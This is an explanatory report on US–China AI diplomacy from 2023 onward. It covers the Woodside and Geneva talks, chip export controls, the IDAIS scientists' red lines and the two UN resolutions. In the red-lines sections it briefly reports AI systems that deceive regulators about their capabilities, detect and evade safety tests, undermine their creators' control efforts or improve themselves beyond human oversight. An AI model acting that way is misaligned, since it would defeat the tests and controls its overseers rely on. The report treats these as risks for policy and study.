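# US–China AI dialogue in 2024: the Geneva talks, the scientists' dialogues and the Lima nuclear statement

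## Why the two governments agreed to talk about AI

In May 2024, officials from the United States and China met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on artificial intelligence (AI). That year, each country also co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. In November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Senior scientists from both countries and elsewhere held their own meetings in Beijing and Venice and proposed limits on dangerous AI systems.

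Diplomats call official talks between governments, such as the Geneva meeting, "track one". "Track two" talks are unofficial and involve scientists, scholars and former officials, who can try out ideas but cannot bind their governments. In "track 1.5" talks, serving officials join in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Track-one meetings are closed to the public, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately. The US and Chinese readouts of the summit that led to the AI talks differ on what the talks were for.

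Rivals who are not ready for a treaty can still take confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that lower the risk of one side misjudging the other. Examples include hotlines, advance notifications and telephone calls between theater commanders, the officers in charge of each military's forces in a region. At the same summit, Biden and Xi agreed to resume calls between American and Chinese theater commanders.

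### The Woodside summit

The two presidents met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli Estate in Woodside, California, for the first time in a year. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they agreed that their governments should hold talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), wrote only that they had agreed to promote dialogue in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI", without specifying what the talks would cover. Elsewhere in the Chinese readout, Xi names AI, along with climate change, as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests, but there is no mention of risk or AI safety.

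Biden's public account matched his staff's. At a news conference that evening, he described an agreement to begin expert discussions on the safety and risks of AI (Chalfant, 2023, *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation*). Xi's private view is harder to establish. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to understand that the technology required some form of cooperation. Sullivan believed that they "had a conviction on that and authorized it", though with much less urgency than the Americans felt. He was recalling the events two and a half years later, and his account gives only the American side.

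AI was one of three main areas of agreement at Woodside. The presidents also set up a working group on counternarcotics, where Washington's main concern was the Chinese chemicals used to make fentanyl. They restored contact between the two militaries through high-level communication, annual defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between theater commanders. The AI talks were the slowest to start, and the delegations first met six months after the summit. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) noted that the top generals had already spoken by telephone in December and defence officials had met in January, while talks on fentanyl were also under way.

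The leaders also argued about technology. In the Chinese readout, Xi complains that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asks Biden to lift the sanctions. In the American readout, Biden insists that the United States will keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security. Each government published its own leader's statement on this point and left out the other's.

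### What Washington wanted to keep

The argument was largely about chips. Developers need many advanced chips to train capable AI systems, and American firms and their partners dominate both the design of those chips and the machines that make them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses American exports, restricted what China could buy and manufacture. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the rules. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or items destined for a supercomputer. They also needed one to supply factories in China that made chips above set technical thresholds, such as logic chips with an advanced transistor design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. If the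 factory was Chinese-owned, the bureau would start from a "presumption of denial". Americans also needed a licence to support production at any factory in China above the thresholds. The bureau cited military uses of the technology, including weapons of mass destruction and faster military planning, and its use in human rights abuses.

A year later, on 17 October 2023, the bureau tightened the rules, as *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains. One of the original tests was how fast a chip communicated with other chips. The new rules dropped that test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for "performance density", which the bureau added to prevent future workarounds. Exporters had to notify the government before they shipped certain chips just below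 the limits. The rules also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, even if a foreign subsidiary took delivery. They exempted chips for consumer products.

AI was now a major part of the justification. The bureau argued that advanced AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions and be used in electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Washington was therefore proposing to discuss AI as a danger to everyone while trying to keep the Chinese military from obtaining it. The Commerce Department had a part in both efforts. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists Commerce officials among the delegation to Geneva.

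The Biden administration saw no contradiction in holding talks with a rival. At a press briefing before the Geneva meeting, a senior official quoted anonymously by Radio Free Asia compared the talks to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union, in which the two sides tried to prevent nuclear war while remaining enemies. The administration wanted an exchange of views "focused on risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems", and did not expect an agreement. It also planned to raise its concerns about the Chinese military's use of AI.

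Washington did not offer to relax the controls. After talks with his Chinese counterpart in Bangkok in January 2024, Sullivan warned that another round of restrictions would follow because controls had to change as the technology did, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. The two governments' positions had not changed by the end of Biden's term. At a November briefing, transcribed in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan acknowledged that Beijing objected to the controls "both publicly and privately" and said that Biden had again refused to give way.

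### What Beijing wanted instead

China had set out its own programme a month before Woodside. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after the tighter American rules, in his opening speech to the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas investment scheme. A text of that length was presumably in preparation before the rules came out, but parts of it read as a reply to American policy.

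The United States would have had no difficulty accepting parts of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full. China called on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", proposed testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and urged countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. Other clauses were more confrontational. China said every country, whatever its size or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others from developing AI, and opposed disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text does not name the United States or its chip rules, but the reference to them is clear.

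The Initiative ends by supporting discussions, within the United Nations framework, of an international institution to govern AI, and by demanding more representation of developing countries. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists the UN discussions and assistance to developing countries among the Initiative's core components. The UN was a natural place for China to seek such an institution, since China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and the United States cannot exclude it, as it can from a group of US allies. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang Jun (2023) asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative as a document of the General Assembly.

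When the two governments considered talks, Washington was concerned about what advanced AI systems might do, while Beijing was concerned about who was allowed to build them and who would write the rules.

### Contacts before the official talks

Two weeks before Woodside, the United States and China had already endorsed a common text on AI. They were among the twenty-eight countries that, with the European Union, joined a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or failures of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The participants resolved to identify shared risks, support research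 and meet again. The declaration sets no limits on AI systems and lets each country choose its own approach, so joining it committed them to little. It does show that Chinese officials would accept the language of catastrophic risk in a document that Western governments had shaped.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) was more detailed. It began in October 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024, always discreetly and, when in person, in third countries. Colin Kahl led the American team in its later years. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels, several specialists in international relations and some members who preferred to stay anonymous among the Chinese team. Much of the work was on terminology. The Chinese experts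 proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams reached joint interpretations of 25. For the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published and did not try to force a single wording.

The two institutions' accounts differ on nuclear weapons. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in April 2024, says the experts had built a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must keep control of the final decision to use them. Seven months later, the two presidents affirmed much the same in Lima. The report CISS issued a day after Brookings' covers risks, terminology, military scenarios and governance, but does not mention nuclear decisions. This omission does not contradict the Brookings account, and a Chinese institution might well have hesitated to publish on nuclear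 command before its government had made a statement.

The dialogue's role in bringing about the official talks is uncertain. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a confident judgement that, without the dialogue, AI would probably not have been among the seven items the leaders took away from their summit. Neither government's readout gives it any credit. Xiao and Zhu, writing from the Tsinghua side in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, say the discussions "progressed haltingly" between 2019 and 2024 as strategic differences grew. CISS counts fourteen rounds in its 2026 summary, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) the organisers say the dialogue continued because of mutual interest, not trust.

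AI companies also had a channel. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that three North American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had met confidentially in Geneva in July and October 2023 with a Chinese group from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions (Firstpost 2024). The Shaikh Group, a private mediation body, convened the meetings, according to IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024). The largest Chinese developers did not attend. DailyAI names ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu as absent, and adds that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* adds that governments knew of the meetings. All these accounts rely on the Financial Times report, which cited unnamed sources.

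Few of these contacts concerned the risks that Washington most wanted to discuss. Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022 in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Only two dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced systems. One was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the scientists' series that began in October 2023. Most participants in the other dialogues were foreign-policy and military experts.

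### How seriously Beijing took the risks

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) traces how concern about AI safety reached the Chinese leadership from the country's laboratories during this period. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on machines that improve themselves beyond human ability, and warned of catastrophe if no countermeasures were taken. Few officials took up the theme until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, began to speak about the danger more often and more urgently. Academics advise the Chinese government more than company executives do, so his views spread. A later Carnegie Endowment (2025) study also finds that official interest began with a small group of experts.

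Chinese research on the safety of frontier models then increased. Concordia AI found nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos of red lines that AI must not cross. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears among measures on natural disasters and biosecurity, which Sheehan takes as a sign that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship.

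There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials had long used it for national security and control of content. An official explainer on the plenum's decision covered jobs, privacy and international norms but did not mention runaway systems. Concordia AI, which is broadly hopeful, found little attention to the risks of frontier systems in the premier's 2024 work report or in leaders' visits to AI laboratories, and no new binding rules on them in the preceding six months. Sheehan himself could not tell whether China had gone to Bletchley out of genuine concern or to remain part of the international discussions.

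American participants have been more sceptical, suggesting that Beijing wanted the talks mainly as another place to press for chips. Four people who were in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Xi's complaint at Woodside and the Initiative's clause on coercive measures fit this account. The plenum decision fits it less well, because the Party wrote it to direct its own officials and could hardly expect it to soften an American licensing rule.

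Sullivan's explanation is consistent with both. He told the newspaper that Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI with general human-level ability was close, and so found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". He said they also tended to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some grounds for suspicion, since two rounds of US chip controls were already in force and a third was on the way.

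## The scientists' meetings in Beijing and Venice

Scientists from both countries were drafting limits on AI while the two governments were still arranging their first talks. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track-two series founded in 2023 by computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Zhang is also a former president of Baidu.

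The first meeting was in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In a joint statement, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to define red lines for all developers. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The statement did not specify the red lines, which the participants agreed on in Beijing five months later.

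### Who took part

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit research group FAR.AI, organised both 2024 meetings. It held the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, and the Venice meeting from 6 to 8 September with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.

All four founders signed the Beijing statement, and all except Ya-Qin Zhang signed the Venice one. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed both. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, also signed both, apparently without attending either meeting in person. The New York Times' *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* reports that he joined the Venice meeting remotely, and Concordia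 AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a July 2025 trip as apparently his first to China. A few signatories came from companies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice one.

The officials are harder to identify. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but names none of them. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* treats their attendance as a sign of tacit official endorsement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* mentions British officials among the 24 signatories, but the list in IDAIS's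 *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* has 24 names and no British official. In Venice, most of the policymakers were retired, such as Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, although a serving official of Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed. None of these accounts mentions a serving American official at either meeting.

### The five red lines

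IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared its signatories' task to the scientific and diplomatic work that helped avert nuclear war. It proposed five red lines, and the signatories expected to add more.

The line on replication and improvement rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that designed its own successor unaided would breach it. It is harder to say what counts as "assistance". An engineer who rewrites the training code is clearly assisting, but one who only supplies the computers may not be.

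The rule against power seeking is the vaguest. It bars a system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". A qualifier like "unduly" is necessary because useful work often requires a little power. For example, an AI agent that does a company's purchasing needs access to its accounts. But the signatories gave no baseline for judging how much power is too much.

On weapons, no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. A regulator would have to decide whose ability counts and what to compare it with, since a model that is no help to a specialist might help a novice a great deal. One possible baseline is what the same person could do with only an internet connection. When IDAIS met in London in April 2026, its participants cited controlled studies in which AI gave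 "substantial" help with virology protocols beyond what internet access provided. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes their full statement. Writing a protocol is only part of making a weapon, so the studies indicate that models are close to the limit but don't prove that any has crossed it.

The line on cyberattacks rules out systems that can carry them out "autonomously" and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The signatories did not say how large a loss counts as "serious", and the rule might not cover a criminal who guides a model through each step. The London participants wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If they are right, AI systems have probably crossed this line already, unless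 those systems still depend on a person to direct them.

The rule on deception covers only systems able to "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross one of the other four lines. It is meant to protect the tests, because a model that could hide its skill at hacking would pass a hacking test. "Consistently" presumably allows for an occasional misleading result, though a single one could be enough to get a dangerous model released.

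The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit a system from having these abilities, even if it never uses them. A developer could therefore break the rules with a model that had never done any harm, and nobody would know without testing the model for these abilities.

### How enforcement would work

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to immediately begin registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would adopt common requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The signatories wanted reliable tests to be ready before any model was likely to cross a red line, and developers would have to use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems were safe. They also called for companies and government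 funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Their statement did not include the shutdown rule from Ditchley Park.

In Venice the participants worked on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals, the first of which is for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. National AI safety authorities would meet in an international body to agree on registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and warning signs that trigger a response ("tripwires").

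The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, would require developers of the most capable models to produce a "safety case" before release, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.

The third proposal is for independent research on safety and verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists. Researchers would look for ways to check, without exposing secrets, what developers and perhaps other states claim about their systems. Possible tools include software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wanted the funds to reach "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints a version of the text with a firmer target of a third.

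Suppose a company notifies its national authority of a training run large enough to require registration, then begins training. Midway through, tests show that the model can break into practice networks with very little help. This crosses an early-warning threshold that the authorities have set below the red line on cyberattacks. The company must write a safety case showing that the finished model will not carry out damaging attacks on its own, and the government may forbid further training until independent experts approve the safety case. Auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records then discover that it tested its safeguards only against amateurs. A conscientious authority would block the release. If the authority allowed it, other countries could close their markets.

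This last penalty is blunt because, in the Beijing version, it depends on a country's regulations, so careful companies could also lose foreign customers if their regulator is lax. It would also do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The London participants later acknowledged that such releases are irreversible. Rivals would also have to agree on whose standards to apply. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) complains that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of American industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name". Dong works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the dialogue with Brookings. Yet several of Dong's Tsinghua colleagues had signed the Venice statement, in which safety cases and capability thresholds are central.

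### Objections to the statements

The signatories could not commit their governments, and those from companies did not commit their employers either. Concordia AI pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had taken on no concrete safety measures. Supporters usually reply that such meetings prepare ideas for governments to adopt later. Gardels compares them to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, and credits those conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, and governments had strong reasons of their own to sign those treaties, so his comparison is better evidence that such meetings can influence governments than that they are likely to.

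In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the statement in Beijing, Zhipu became the only Chinese frontier company to join the voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. It is unknown whether the Beijing meeting influenced Zhipu's decision.

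Some Chinese participants said similar things at home, though it is unclear how freely they could speak. Concordia AI found that within about two weeks of the meeting, Xue Lan had told a state-run magazine that countries had an obvious common interest in preventing a loss of control over AI. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, told a Chinese roundtable that AI might lead to human extinction. He suggested spending at least 10 or 15 per cent of research budgets on safety, well below the third he had just endorsed, which suggests that he was giving his own opinion. But a state-run magazine is unlikely to have printed views that the Party disliked. The remarks show that Chinese experts were allowed to discuss the danger, but not what they would have said if the Party had opposed them.

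Measurement has become more of a problem since 2024. Models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi 2026). Dong expects people to keep disagreeing about where to place red lines even with better methods, and wants continuous, independent checks instead of a single certificate. The Venice signatories had partly foreseen the measurement problem. They asked for a safety case as well as testing because, they wrote, testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

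Researchers have nevertheless turned prohibitions of this kind into tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets red lines, and warning levels that come before them, for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. In a companion report, researchers evaluated 18 leading models against these thresholds. Testing for red lines is therefore feasible, but the researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and a model that detected a test might still evade them.

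### The self-improvement line in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, including work on the models that would replace it. The laboratories can argue that this respects the Beijing line because their staff still decide what to train and provide the computers, so every new model has human approval and assistance. But the signatories wrote that no system should "be able to" improve itself without that approval and assistance. On that reading, a system would cross the line if it could do the work without people, even if staff approved every training run.

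Approval can also become a formality. If AI agents run hundreds of experiments overnight and recommend a new training method, the researcher who accepts it in the morning has given explicit approval, perhaps without understanding why the method works. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI would develop faster once it was in charge of its own training, and might go beyond what humans could predict or control. A laboratory could reach that point without breaking the letter of the rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify how much of the work people must do themselves, or at least understand.

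After the Venice meeting, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who had signed both statements, told The New York Times that there was no plan for dealing with models that began to improve themselves, and that it was unclear whom to call if they did.

### Shanghai, London and the question of influence

IDAIS met again in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The participants now treated deception as a present problem, writing that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again called for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines, which they now wanted to be "verifiable" and coordinated by an international body. That September, Hinton and many others signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal for governments to reach an international agreement by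 the end of 2026.

The fifth meeting, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with deliberate misuse. Its participants predicted that people and groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They proposed that governments and developers agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and put these into a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They still listed loss of control as a danger, but a later one. The two governments may find this emphasis easier to accept. Both want to stop criminals from shutting down their hospitals, and they can work on that without agreeing on how soon AI will match human abilities,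 a prospect Sullivan thought Chinese leaders found rather abstract.

The scientists did meet Chinese officials. Besides the unnamed officials in Beijing, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, in July 2025. He also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in drawing up their policies. He gave no example.

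There is better evidence that the signatories had influence than that their statements did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of experts. The association began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, who all signed the statements in Beijing and Venice. But all three already had good government connections. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to have a voice in international discussions, and in June 2025 they saw little sign that the association would test Chinese models itself.

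Similar wording is weaker evidence that the meetings influenced Chinese policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, includes a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency response systems. This resembles the Venice statement, but China had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, months before the Beijing meeting.

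There is even less evidence on the American side. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which resembles part of what the Venice signatories had proposed. But hotlines between rivals are a familiar idea, and officials may well have thought of this one on their own.

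## The Geneva talks and the two United Nations resolutions

On 21 March 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI. American diplomats led the drafting, and China co-sponsored it. Nearly eight weeks later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, where they did not attempt a joint statement. On 1 July, seven weeks after the Geneva talks, the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions passed without a vote.

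### The American resolution

The 11 March draft of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), listed 55 countries as sponsors, but not China. By the time of the debate, more than 120 countries had joined the United States in backing it, according to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, published by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* confirms that China had become a co-sponsor.

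When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, it does not record each country's position, and a government with doubts can stay silent. Co-sponsoring is a clearer sign of support because a government has to put its name to the text. Neither adoption nor co-sponsorship creates a legal duty. SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* describes the resolution as non-binding, which fits its wording, since the Assembly mostly "encourages" governments or "calls upon" them to act.

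Much of the resolution is about development. The Assembly resolved to close the gap in AI between richer and poorer countries, and asked governments to help with funding, training, digital infrastructure and "technology transfer on mutually agreed terms". Because the terms must be mutually agreed, the owner of a technology can refuse to transfer it.

The safety provisions are more specific. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing for risks before anyone uses a system, and to let users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents once it is in use. It also recommended better physical security for AI systems and tools such as watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated material. In the strongest clause, it called on governments to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

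The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, spoke of existential challenges when she introduced the resolution. She said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution's milder preamble lists discrimination, damage to reliable information, accidents and malicious actors among the dangers, but not the loss of human control that worried the scientists in Beijing and Venice. It also limits the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI to systems "in the non-military domain".

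### Who went to Geneva

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold the talks when they met in Beijing in April, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024). The delegations met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side.

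Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The rest of the delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side. He handled the relationship with Washington as a whole, and he briefed the press when Sullivan visited Beijing that August (China Daily, 2024). Axios had reported before the talks that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, would lead the delegation jointly with the foreign ministry, but the Chinese readout lists Yang as the only Chinese chair.

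Besides diplomats, Yang's delegation included officials from the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and AI services. It also included a representative of the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi directs. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, although Washington had planned to raise the Chinese military's use of AI.

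### What American officials expected

At a press briefing four days before the meeting, American officials said that the talks would cover technical risks and were not meant to produce "any particular deliverables". They also ruled out joint research and said that American technology restrictions were "not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks*. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the delegations would discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety", and that officials did not expect a joint statement.

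The officials told Axios and other outlets that election interference was not formally on the agenda but could come up. Asked whether nuclear weapons would be a priority, one said the talks would cover "the full range of risks" and declined to prejudge the details, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Another official acknowledged the rivalry, telling reporters that the United States was "in a competition to shape the rules of the road".

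### The two readouts

Each government published a readout the day after the talks. The White House issued a statement, and Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published the Chinese text with an English translation.

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
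| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework, with the UN in the leading role |
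| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

Both governments reported that they had explained how they understood and managed the risks of AI, and both said the meeting stemmed from the Woodside summit. Only the Chinese government, in its readout, reported a shared view. It said both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, and reaffirmed their commitment to what their presidents had agreed. The White House described an exchange of perspectives and then listed American positions.

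Two phrases in the Chinese original differ slightly from the English translation. The phrase translated as "other issues of mutual concern" more literally means the other concerns of each side, which better describes a meeting where one delegation complained about misuse and the other about restrictions. The UN's "leading role" is literally its role as the "main channel", which leaves more room for talks elsewhere, including with Washington.

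The Americans did not explain what they meant by misuse, but they could have meant any of several things. Before the talks, an official had complained that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, point to China's surveillance of its own citizens and to fears in Congress about political deepfakes, but note that China had banned manipulative deepfakes and the United States had not.

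The Chinese complaint is easier to interpret. Besides its existing controls on chips, Washington was reportedly considering limits on China's access to the most advanced AI models. Keaten and Chan add that giving the UN a leading role could sideline the United States. The White House twice used the language of the March resolution, which it knew China had sponsored, calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and for benefits to poorer countries.

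Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reported that officials from both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war set off by a computer. A subject's absence from the readouts is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it.

### The Chinese resolution

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, introduced the Chinese resolution on 1 July. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a Xinhua report in China Daily. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered 78/311, is also a set of recommendations. "Capacity-building" here means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to develop and use AI.

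Both resolutions begin with a promise to bridge the "artificial intelligence and other digital divides" between and within countries. The Chinese one has more detail on how to do it. In it, the Assembly suggested training courses, policy exchanges, voluntary joint laboratories and centres for capacity-building, and asked UN agencies to provide advice and other help. It also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries. The Assembly encouraged richer countries to provide more money and technical help, but set no amount and obliged no one to pay.

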